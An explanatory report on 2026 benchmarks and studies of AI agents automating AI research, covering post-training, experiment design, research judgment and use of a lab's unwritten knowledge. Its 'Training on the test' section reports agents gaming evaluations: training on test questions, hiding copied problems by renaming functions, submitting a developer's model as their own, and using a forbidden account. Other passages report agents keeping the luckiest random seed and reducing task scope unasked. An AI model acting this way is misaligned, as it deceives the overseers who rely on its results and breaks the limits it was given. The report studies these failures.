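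Claude Code with Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of 23.2 percent. The base models scored 7.5 percent, and the versions that their developers had post-trained scored 51.1 percent. Base models often score below their ability because they answer in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, the base models reached 18.1 percent. Much of the agents' improvement may therefore have come from teaching the models how to present an answer. The team expects agents to reach about 30 percent fairly easily this way, but thinks that going much further will take harder techniques.

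A run by the older Claude Opus 4.5 shows both the skill and the inexperience of these agents. It had to improve a base model that solved none of the coding problems in a first check. It found about 203,000 training examples, filtered out those that resembled the test, and began training. The job timed out after nearly six hours, 38 percent complete, which a quick estimate of the training time would have prevented. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file, and trained again on 30,000. The final model solved 37 percent of the problems.

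In a few cases, agents trained better-scoring versions of a model than its developer had. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent on a tool-use test, while Google's own version scored 67 percent. But the agent only had to improve the score on that test, whereas Google had trained its version for many purposes.

More recent models have closed part of the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports scores from November for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol raised the model's score from 4.5 to 36.5 percent, while the developer's version scored 44.8. The agent's version scored higher on tool use, 93.5 percent against 84.0, but lower on creative writing, where another language model judges the answers, 13.6 against 49.2.

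Added structure can help, as it did in Curation-Bench. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raised PostTrainBench scores, for example by organizing alternative data experiments in a tree and recording each result. RSI-Dojo itself generates practice tasks for training agents to do post-training. If this practice works well, models may be able to learn to search less narrowly.

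*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, July 2026) used a model closer to those that labs use. It gave agents a base model with 35 billion parameters and let them change only the training data and a few settings. The agents diagnosed the model's weaknesses and wrote or adapted training data to fix them, with Claude Opus 4.8 producing the worked examples. Each run had a budget of 16 hours and $500 for training. The four agents were Claude Code with Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Terra.

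| Test | Before training | Lowest of four agents | Highest of four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 12.0% | 33.0% | 46.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7.0% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.0% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 1.1% | 5.6% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 30.0% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 61.0% | 52.0% | 65.0% |

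The largest gains came on tests where the model started with a low score. On the science test, where it started at 61 percent, two of the four agents lowered its score and the best raised it by only four points. The scores are also noisy. One trained model scored 64 percent on the science questions during development and 52 percent on the same questions in the final evaluation.

A later attempt beat the first in 14 of 24 runs, which Meng and colleagues take as a sign of research ability, but this count doesn't show that agents generally learn from their results. A typical run had four or five attempts. If these had differed only by luck, each would have been equally likely to be the best, so a later one would have beaten the first in about three-quarters of runs, more than the 58 percent observed. Some of the improvement was surely real, since on AIME one agent stayed below 15 percent for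 eight attempts and then jumped to 55.

The same team also had an agent running on Kimi K2.6 prepare training data to improve Kimi K2.6 itself. The agent worked for 12 hours and spent about $740, but none of its datasets improved the model. Before retraining, Kimi K2.6 solved 33 percent of a set of software tasks. The agent's first scored attempt lowered this to 8 percent because its conversion script had dropped part of every example, and later attempts reached 21 percent. The agent then trained the model on a single 39-token example, which should have left it almost unchanged, and got 22 percent, its best result. Something other than the data, perhaps the way the system ran the retrained model, may therefore have lowered the scores by several points.

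Most agents in Vals AI's post-training task likewise made their starting model worse. These results matter more for labs than the gains on raw models, because lab engineers have to improve on a recipe that is already good.

### Training on the test

Rank's team had a language model audit the agents' code and data, and gave any run that broke the rules the base model's score. In one set of runs, the audit raised 23 flags for five agents. MiniMax M2.5 trained the base model on all 448 questions of a science test, repeated ten times, and its code included a comment that the purpose was to overfit. Claude Opus 4.6 copied problems from a coding test and added a suffix to the function names, which hid the copying. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted the developer's finished model as its own.

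Early in one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged that it was not allowed to use an OpenAI account to generate training data. More than four hours later, after many failed attempts, it did so. Rank's team thinks the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context window. The same agent repeatedly trained on the tool-use test, whose questions are labeled "train" on Hugging Face, a mistake a careless engineer could also make. The agent's 89 percent on that test must come from a run that passed the audit, although an audit can miss training on test questions.

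Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. The team suggests that more capable agents find more ways to cheat, which is plausible, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags.

The audit also flagged behavior close to ordinary engineering. Opus 4.6 went through the tool-use questions that the model it was training had failed, by number, and wrote training data aimed at those failures. Engineers are supposed to study a model's failures and find data that addresses them. This is a problem here because the model was then scored on the same questions. A lab that leaves curation to an agent therefore needs further tests that the agent never sees.

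Curation-Bench and RSIBench-Data prevent some of this cheating, because agents submit data and the benchmark's software trains and tests the models. Both prohibit copying test questions, and Curation-Bench rejects selections that overlap with them. But neither has a separate set of questions for the final score, so an agent can still tailor its data to the tests.

### Gains beyond the target test

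ParetoRSI-Gym, released in October 2026, shows agents a model's full answers on one set of questions but uses a hidden set for scoring. Agents have to improve the model's performance in mathematics, code, science, medicine and finance at once. Each agent had five rounds to find data on Hugging Face and fine-tune a base model with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

Claude Code with Opus 5 raised the hidden scores by an average of 2.3 percentage points across three base models. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol raised them by 0.6 points, and CheetahClaw, an open-source scaffold running a small DeepSeek model, lowered them by 0.3. The gains are small but seem to reflect more than memorized questions. They are weaker evidence of broad ability, because Wang and colleagues took the hidden questions from the same test as the visible ones in four of the five subjects and used a different test only for code.

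Results varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. With Opus 5 as the agent, one model gained 14.8 points in medicine, partly because it learned to end its answers with the letter of an option. Mathematics scores mostly fell. In seven of nine combinations of agent and model, the agent continued past its best result on the visible questions. A simple rule to keep the best version fixes that, but it doesn't help when the best version for medicine differs from the best one for mathematics. An engineer at the lab then has to choose between them, knowing which losses the lab can accept.

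The scaffold mattered about as much as the model. With the same newer DeepSeek model and the same base model, the gain was 4.3 points in Codex, 2.6 in Claude Code and 0.2 in CheetahClaw, although each figure comes from a single run.

Agents' gains can also carry over to quite different tests. In *CurateEvo* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 rewrote the program that turns raw records of agents at work into training data. After each round of training, GPT-5.4 looked at the tasks the new model had failed, changed the program to address them, and then cut redundant data to save computing power. The system undid changes that didn't help. On three benchmarks not used in this loop, the trained model scored higher than models trained with earlier curation methods, by an average of 3.2 points with human-annotated data and 2.7 points with records from real users. People designed the loop,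 including the rule for undoing changes, so the agent had less chance to stray from its task than in the other tests.

### Data work outside the benchmarks

All these benchmarks either provide the data or let a model generate it. Labs also buy data, and someone has to find the owner, decide what an archive is worth and negotiate a license before the lab can train on the whole archive. An agent could help by reading samples and drafting contracts, but none of these benchmarks tests whether it can judge a price or whether a publisher would deal with it.

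Labs also pay people to write examples and compare answers. Engineers have to write instructions for these workers, notice when they misunderstand or rush, and decide what to do when they disagree. The benchmarks don't include this work because they use fixed answers, programs or language models, rather than people, to judge results.

Another gap is building environments for reinforcement learning. Scale Labs, the research arm of a company that sells training data, wrote in October 2026 that making them realistic, accurate and scalable at once is the hard part of scaling reinforcement learning. Scale has an interest in saying so, but the work is certainly important. In PostTrainBench, agents relied almost entirely on fine-tuning with worked examples. Only Claude models used reinforcement learning, and their rewards were simple checks for a correct answer. AI can clearly help, as the lab employee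 who built about a thousand environments with internal tools found. The tests don't show whether an agent could tell which environments teach a model something useful.

The benchmarks also never require an agent to commit to a data mixture for a run that is too expensive to repeat. The full run for ZGCM-1 had about 25 times as many parameters and 140 times as many tokens as the small runs that tested its mixtures. Training compute grows roughly with the product of the two, so the full run used about 3,500 times as much compute as one test. Frontier runs are far larger. Engineers have to decide whether the mixture that did best in small runs will also do best in the full run, and they usually get only one full run to find out.

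Post-training is becoming more expensive to repeat. Lambert (2026) explains in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that modern post-training takes many rounds of generating new answers, scoring them and training on them. He says the full process is quickly becoming unaffordable for outsiders, much as pre-training had by early 2023. If the cost keeps rising, labs will also be able to afford fewer full-scale runs, and an agent that improves its data through a series of small changes will have to test more of them on small models.

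## Whether AI can choose and design experiments

The agents in the data tests knew what they had to improve and got a score after every attempt. A research engineer often starts with a vague question, a limited number of chips and far more ideas than she can test. In 2026, agents designed good experiments, sometimes better ones than experts did, when someone else supplied the question and a score to raise. They did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer a question.

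### From a question to an experiment

Suppose an engineer wonders whether training on worked solutions would make a model better at mathematics. She needs a more specific claim to test, for example that replacing 5 percent of the web text with worked solutions raises the score on a mathematics test by at least half a point for the same amount of computing. That claim is a hypothesis because a few training runs could show it to be wrong.

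She also needs a control. If she compares the new mixture only with the old one, a better score might mean that the model benefits from more mathematics of any kind. So she might add runs in which ordinary mathematical text replaces the same 5 percent. She should also decide beforehand what each result would change. If worked solutions are so expensive that a gain of less than half a point wouldn't justify buying them, her experiment has to distinguish a half-point gain from no gain. If she would add them whatever the result, she doesn't need to run the experiment.

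Chance makes this expensive. Two runs on the same data get different scores, because they start from different random values and see the text in a different order. Say these scores have a standard deviation σ of 1 point, and she wants to detect a gain δ of 0.5 points. She uses a two-sided test at the 5 percent level and wants 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain if it is real. The number of runs she needs in each arm, or group of identical runs, is

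n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

which comes to 63. Comparing the new mixture with the old one therefore takes 126 runs. If each run uses eight chips for a day at $2 per chip-hour, the comparison costs about $48,000, and testing 20 such ideas costs nearly a million dollars. A gain of 2 points would take only about four runs per arm.

Good design can reduce the number of runs. She could run the two mixtures in pairs that share the same random starting values. If the scores within a pair have a correlation of 0.75, she needs only 16 pairs.

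Running only four copies per arm would save money, but the test would detect a real half-point gain only about 10 percent of the time, so an engineer would learn very little from a negative result. Suppose that ten of her 100 ideas would each bring the half-point gain and the rest do nothing. With 63 runs per arm, she would find about eight of the good ideas and wrongly accept about two useless ones. With four, she would still accept about two useless ones but find only about one good idea. She can't afford 63 runs per arm for all 100 ideas, so someone has to choose which ones to test that thoroughly.

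### Predicting a large run from small ones

A lab can't repeat a frontier training run even four times. Its engineers use proxy experiments instead and extrapolate the results with a scaling law, a formula for how the prediction error falls as training uses more computing power. A common form is

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the prediction error, C is the computing power used, and E is the error that no amount of training would remove. Engineers estimate E, A and α by fitting the curve to small runs of several sizes.

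Here are two imaginary recipes, with C measured in multiples of the smallest run. Both have E = 1.7. Recipe 1 has A = 1 and α = 0.10, and recipe 2 has A = 1.05 and α = 0.11.

| Computing power | Error with recipe 1 | Error with recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.700 | 2.750 |
| 100 | 2.331 | 2.333 |
| 3,500 | 2.142 | 2.128 |

Recipe 2 is worse in the small runs and better in the largest one. The difference in scale between the smallest and largest runs is about the same as between ZGCM-1's data tests and its full run. An engineer who tested only the smallest size would choose the wrong recipe. Testing at 100 times that size would show the gap between the recipes closing, but the remaining difference of 0.002 could easily be chance. She would then have to decide whether the trend is reliable enough to choose the recipe for the full run, or whether to pay for a larger test. The formula also doesn't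 predict problems that appear only at full scale, such as a run that diverges because of low-precision arithmetic.

### Two questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested the whole skill with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. They then asked the paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

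The team reported two such evaluations in August 2026. The first was on how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The second was on how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 of API credit to run on, separate credit for chips, and full web access. Each agent's goal was to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

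| Criterion | Personas | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

An overall score of 2 means "reject" and 1 means "strong reject".

The agents' first hypotheses resembled the two authors' own early ideas, and both authors were impressed by the literature reviews. The agents also repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They went wrong mostly in what they did with the results. Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures in the logs: poor judgment about what a publishable result requires, uncreative responses to problems in the research design, weak backtracking, poor awareness of resources, and drift from instructions.

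The agents tested their ideas on small artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped any idea that failed. The tabular-data agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Tests this small can miss real effects, as can the comparison with four runs per arm. The agent still argued that no detector of the kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

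Criticism didn't help the agents much. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the authors later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, where a researcher might have redesigned the experiment. They reran individual experiments, but neither agent started over with a different approach, although each could have started a new subagent that had no record of the failed attempts.

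Both agents left more than half of their API credit unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. The personas agent had planned to explore for at least 36 hours but stopped after five. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them.

Some of these failures look easier to fix than others. A scaffold can enforce a page limit or prevent an agent from stopping early. It is harder to write a rule for deciding whether a failed test is reason to drop an idea or only shows that the test was too weak. The team had already tried a related rule, a 48-hour minimum for exploration that a subagent could waive if it judged the exploration sufficient.

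The team repeated the tabular-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw similar mistakes. This agent found and used a dataset in which the data had really shifted, which was a clear improvement, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. It also had the opposite budget problem, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, before it had properly scaled up its best candidate.

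The evidence has limits besides the small number of projects. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report failure instead. A software fault reset the tabular-data agent's session 14 times, and it lost some context each time. The graders' bias alone probably doesn't explain the low scores, since the AI reviewers mostly rejected the papers too. But the agents' own reviewer saw only bad papers, so nobody knows whether it would have recognized a good one.

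Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the experiment on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They had been unable to test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, properly because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Other groups have since tested newer models on related work. Lee and colleagues had agents write follow-ups to scientific papers and also found weak backtracking. The agents checked their own work leniently and reduced the scope of the task without being asked. They had no time limit, and the software relaunched them up to four or five times to improve unfinished work, so more time would probably not have solved the problem.

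### A research problem with a score

Agents have done far better on a research problem that came with a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked how a weak model can train a stronger one, a small-scale version of a problem people may face when they supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The weak model labels the training examples, often incorrectly, and the strong model has to learn from those labels without copying the mistakes.

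The team measured success by the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak model's score, C is the strong model's score after training on correct labels, and S is the strong model's score after training with the method. If W is 60 percent and C is 80 percent, a method that brings the strong model to 64.6 percent recovers 23 percent of the gap, and one that brings it to 79.4 percent recovers 97 percent.

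Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23 percent. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 percent in five days. According to Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the researchers. If they worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Still, the agents proposed their own hypotheses and designed their own experiments, and some succeeded in directions the researchers had expected to fail.

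People had chosen the problem and how to score it, and had given each of the nine agents a different direction to start from. Without those starting directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches and made slower progress, much as the agents in Curation-Bench kept adjusting one idea. The agents also cheated. For example, they could submit as many answers as they liked, so they tried different random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best.

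The methods did not always work in new settings. The best one also worked on mathematics and code, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they adapted the method poorly. If production runs varied as much as the runs in the worked example, it would take 63 runs per arm to tell whether the 0.5-point gain was real.

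Opus 4.6 is an older model than the Opus 4.8 that failed the shadow evaluations, so the difference in results is probably due more to the problems than to the models. Every submission in the weak-to-strong study returned a number, so an agent could see immediately when an approach wasn't working and never had to judge whether a result was good enough.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments when a separate agent writes the code. The model under test describes an experiment, reads the results and decides what to do next. The programming agent always runs on Claude Opus 4.8. The eight tasks are secret but include curating data, pre-training language models and fine-tuning them. Twenty-four human experts, who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, did the same job with the same programming agent, but they weren't allowed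 to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best expert on a task needs 40 hours of chip time to reach some score and a model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, but the confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of its lead is very uncertain. It also cost about a thirtieth as much as the average expert. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of about 1.7, with an interval that extends below 1, so the experts may have been better.

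The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results relative to the experts', regardless of how long they took, had doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up. So newer models reach an expert's result much sooner, but their final lead over the experts is growing more slowly. A lab that is short of chips for experiments would gain a lot from reaching the same results sooner, while a lab that hopes for methods no expert would have found needs better final results.

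Jaffe and Sherburn also put their estimate into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which moved the median date of superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive. It assumes that skill on their eight tasks represents skill in frontier development, but they deliberately chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to check. They also supplied the research problem every time.

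Even so, their result suggests that research judgment is more than one skill. A model can be better than experts at deciding what to try next for a known goal and still be poor at deciding what would count as an answer. The trend also suggests that shadow evaluations from the summer of 2026 may understate what agents could do by the end of the year, at least in designing individual experiments.

### Better than the human, when the human was wrong

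Anthropic has tested this kind of decision on its own researchers' work. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were using Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of these sessions, it found that the researcher had taken a detour that wasted effort before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw the work from before the detour and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

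Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 percent of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so 64 percent of the time. Anthropic calls this an early signal that models are getting better at the judgments that research depends on. It adds in a footnote that in 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had already been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

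These results depend heavily on which moments were chosen. Suppose two researchers each choose a sensible next step 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If we look only at moments when the first researcher went wrong, the second will look better in about 80 percent of them, even though the two are equally good. A model could therefore score 64 percent on the researchers' mistakes and still have worse judgment than they do.

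Anthropic says itself that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. Its two sets of moments allow a rough estimate of what a fairer one would show. Let q be the share of moments at which the researcher is about to go wrong, assume that every other moment resembles the 127 strong ones, and suppose the 20 percent figure holds for Mythos Preview. The model would then offer the better step in this share of all moments:

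0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

If researchers make mistakes a fifth of the time, the model would win 29 percent of the comparisons. It would win half only if they made mistakes more than two-thirds of the time. The real figure could differ because many decisions are neither clear mistakes nor clearly strong, but the model would have to do much better on those to change the conclusion.

The judge's view of the session may also have helped the models. The judge could see that the researcher's choice had led to a detour, but not whether the model's suggestion would have led to one too, because nobody carried it out.

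The comparison between models is more reliable, because all the models were tested on the same moments. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is about twice its standard error, even if we treat the two results as separate samples, so Mythos Preview was probably better than Opus 4.5 at finding a way to recover from a researcher's mistake.

That ability could give an engineer a useful second opinion. But she doesn't know in advance which of her decisions are mistakes, and if she always followed the model, she would also replace many good steps with worse ones. She would still have to judge each suggestion herself. An agent working alone would need to recognize its own detours, which the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly.

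### Predicting which ideas will work

A lab with thousands of ideas has to reject most of them untested. It would help if AI could predict which ones will succeed, but researchers themselves often disagree about this. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers compared research proposals written by a model. At first, they agreed on which proposal was better only 53 percent of the time. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement reached 68 percent on the judgments they felt strongly about.

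Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs in which one proposal had scored much higher than the other. They estimate that a researcher would agree with the benchmark's answer on 77 percent of these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it on 60 percent, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than chance. Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark measures only whether a model's choices match the researchers' opinions, which may be wrong.

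Opinions about untested ideas can be misleading. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a study by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which experts rated language models' research ideas as more novel than people's. The models' advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out. Models also tend to judge ideas too generously. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell sound methods from unsound ones before anyone ran the experiments, using 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Kanke summarizes the result as a strong bias toward approval.

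Another way to judge models' proposals is to compare them with what researchers went on to study, as *IdeaTaste* (2026) does using research from 2026. It includes two models trained before that year, because newer ones may have been trained on the papers they are supposed to predict. A proposal that nobody pursued isn't necessarily bad, so human reviewers also judge whether such proposals are weak or merely untried.

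Kanke avoided some of these problems by having every proposed experiment run. In October 2026, six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, read seven recent papers on language processing. They proposed 415 small experiments, predicted whether each would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked them. Separate agents carried out the experiments, and three models judged the results. The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious.

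The agents were not as good at choosing among their own ideas. Each listed five experiments, and its first choice matched the judges' favorite 38 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. But the experiment it had written down first matched the judges' favorite about as often. The agents tended to write down obvious experiments first and then rank the list in roughly the order they had written it. Their first choices were also more likely than their last to turn out as predicted. An engineer with a limited budget often prefers experiments with less predictable results, since she learns little from an experiment if she already knows how it will come out.

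Kanke scored the agents' predictions by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, so zero is perfect and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often experiments passed. However, a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five proposals did about as well as the agent that had designed them.

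These results have no human baseline, and human researchers may also favor whatever they thought of first. The agents knew that all their experiments would run, so they had little reason to rank them carefully.

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, used a language model to choose which experiments an agent ran. The agent improves machine-learning programs step by step. Normally it writes one new version, runs it and continues from the best one so far. Foster's team had it write 15 versions at each step, and the language model chose which one to run by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. They tested this on AIRS-Bench, where agents try to match the best published results.

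| How the agent chose what to run | Average score after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A model read the candidates and earlier results | 0.711 |
| A model also ran small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Ran every candidate and kept the best, with the extra runs not counted | 0.748 |

With pilot experiments, the agent got about 70 percent of the improvement it would have gotten from running every candidate. With either kind of preference model, the agent took about 15 hours to reach the score the original agent reached in 24. But on a randomly chosen task, a run with a preference model beat a run without one only about 59 percent of the time.

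Foster and colleagues also measured how often a model could pick the better of two candidates from earlier runs. Individual frontier models were right 65 to 67 percent of the time by reasoning alone. Accuracy rose to 79 percent with five minutes of pilot experiments and to 84 percent with four hours. Five minutes of testing improved accuracy more than all the extra reasoning the team tried. The team had removed pairs with nearly equal results, so these figures are probably higher than they would be on the close decisions that engineers find hardest.

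How well a pilot predicts the full run depends on the shortcuts it takes. Agents often saved time by training on part of the data, which made their predictions less reliable. Some also removed the schedule that changes the size of the model's adjustments during training, or simplified how the program varied its training examples. Accuracy then fell sharply, because the full programs often depended on those parts. An engineer who designs a proxy experiment for a frontier run must also decide what she can safely leave out, but the difference in scale between her experiment and the full run is much larger.

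The preference models also chose better when given more of the earlier experiments and their scores. The agents in this study had only the record of their own search, which was at most a day old, while a lab has years of such results, including many unpublished failures.

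## Whether AI can work with a lab's unwritten knowledge

A lab's archive of past experiments is most useful to people who already know the background. Suppose a manager asks for a comparison between a new data filter and one the lab dropped last year. An engineer who was there knows that her team dropped the old filter because it was slow, and that a later rewrite fixed this. She knows that a bug in the test software made all the March scores too high. She also knows that the colleague in charge of the data mixture has to agree to any change, and that he never accepts a gain seen in only one run. An agent without this knowledge could write flawless code and still test the slow version of the filter and rely on the inflated March scores.

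Better records would supply some of this knowledge:

| What the engineer knows | What a record could supply | What would still be hard to learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Why the team dropped the old filter | The reason, and the results at the time | Whether the reason still holds |
| Which scores are unreliable | A warning beside the March scores | A sense that a new score looks wrong before anyone has found a bug |
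| Whose approval matters | A list of who is in charge of what | Who is likely to object, and to what |
| What standard the work must meet | A checklist and examples of accepted work | How to judge a case the checklist doesn't cover |

People leave much of the middle column unwritten because writing takes time and the person who finds a bug can't know who will need the warning later. The last column is closer to tacit knowledge, which people can't fully put into words. They mostly learn it by making decisions, seeing what happens and hearing what their colleagues think. An agent might learn the same way, but only if it gets that feedback and retains it for the next task.

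### Joining a project halfway

*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can take the next step in somebody else's research project. A team from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and five Chinese universities built its 75 tasks from researchers' sessions with AI agents and the files used in them. Each task starts at a real request partway through a session. The agent gets the project's files as they were at that moment, 41 on average, including outdated drafts and the remains of failed attempts. It also gets a summary of the earlier requests that still apply, about ten per task.

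A language model grades each task on about 16 yes-or-no checks, and the agent succeeds only if it passes all of them. In November 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on 66.2 percent of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 56.9 percent. The other five models each succeeded on less than 40 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol ran in a different scaffold from the rest, which may account for some of its lead.

GPT-6.1 Sol passed 93 percent of the individual checks, and 47 of its 76 failed runs missed only one or two of them. An engineer could probably fix one mistake quickly if she knew where it was, but finding it might take longer than fixing it.

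One task was to repair a broken training program that matches photographs to three-dimensional scans. In two attempts, training started again and the model's parameters changed as they should. One attempt passed all 20 checks, but the other passed only 16 because the agent had changed how the program labeled overlapping regions and calculated its error, contrary to the reference paper in the project's files. A researcher who checked only that training was running would have unknowingly tested a different method.

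Lin and colleagues also regraded three models' work using only part of the checklist:

| Checks that count | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request itself and general professional norms | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.8% |
| Also earlier decisions and the project's own materials | 40.0% | 31.6% | 28.4% |
| Also unstated needs that came out in later rework | 39.6% | 30.7% | 28.0% |

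Any extra checks would lower these scores, because failing one check fails the whole task. But three models that had nearly tied ended up as much as 12 points apart, so the project-specific checks seem to measure something the general checks don't.

Checking for the unstated needs in the last row lowered the models' scores by less than one point. Many runs that missed these needs had probably failed already. The team also kept these checks only where a competent researcher could have inferred the need at the time, and left out personal preferences. So ARE-bench mostly measures whether agents use written project knowledge. The team even worked out which earlier requests still applied, which is much of the work in the filter example.

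Agents again did worse at designing experiments than at coding. Averaged over the seven models, they passed every design check in 59 percent of the tasks that had design checks, and every code check in 71 percent of those that had code checks. Tasks had six or seven checks of each kind on average. The tasks weren't frontier labs' projects, though. Only eight of the 75 used AI chips, and none used more than four chips.

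### Doing a research institute's work

Benchmarks of office work usually give the model most of what it needs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three such benchmarks for Epoch AI and concluded that even high scores wouldn't imply full automation, because the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained. Epoch then tested AI on its own work. Staff at the research institute don't train frontier models, but they design experiments, analyze data and write up results to a house standard.

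In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the test, which Epoch calls the Epoch Automation Reports. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new hire, and one attempt at each task, with no human help.

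*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that work by the leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. By Epoch's standard, someone would have had to reject or revise the models' work on every task. The 65 percent isn't comparable with GPT-6.1 Sol's 66 percent on ARE-bench, which is the share of tasks it completed without a single miss.

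In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experienced employee would probably have suspected the setup first. Doing so requires no knowledge of Epoch, so the mistake looks more like poor research judgment than missing context.

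The graphic design task is better evidence about house standards. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. The model didn't pick up the standard implicit in the examples.

Epoch had also dropped a simpler chart task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that models can do keeps the average score down, so a flat score in future editions wouldn't mean that AI had stopped taking over work at Epoch.

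*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on a newer group of six models. None met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's combined benchmark index.

The conditions were stricter than those most employees face. A new hire with one attempt and no chance to ask questions might fail many of these tasks too, but would normally get comments and improve. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an earlier trial that included feedback. In February, Anson Ho had Claude Opus 4.5 write an article and gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The model added the missing graphs and links but introduced new errors, and Ho felt he would be better off rewriting the article from scratch. Opus 4.5 is now several generations old, so the trial is weak evidence of how well the newest models take feedback.

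### Code that passes its tests

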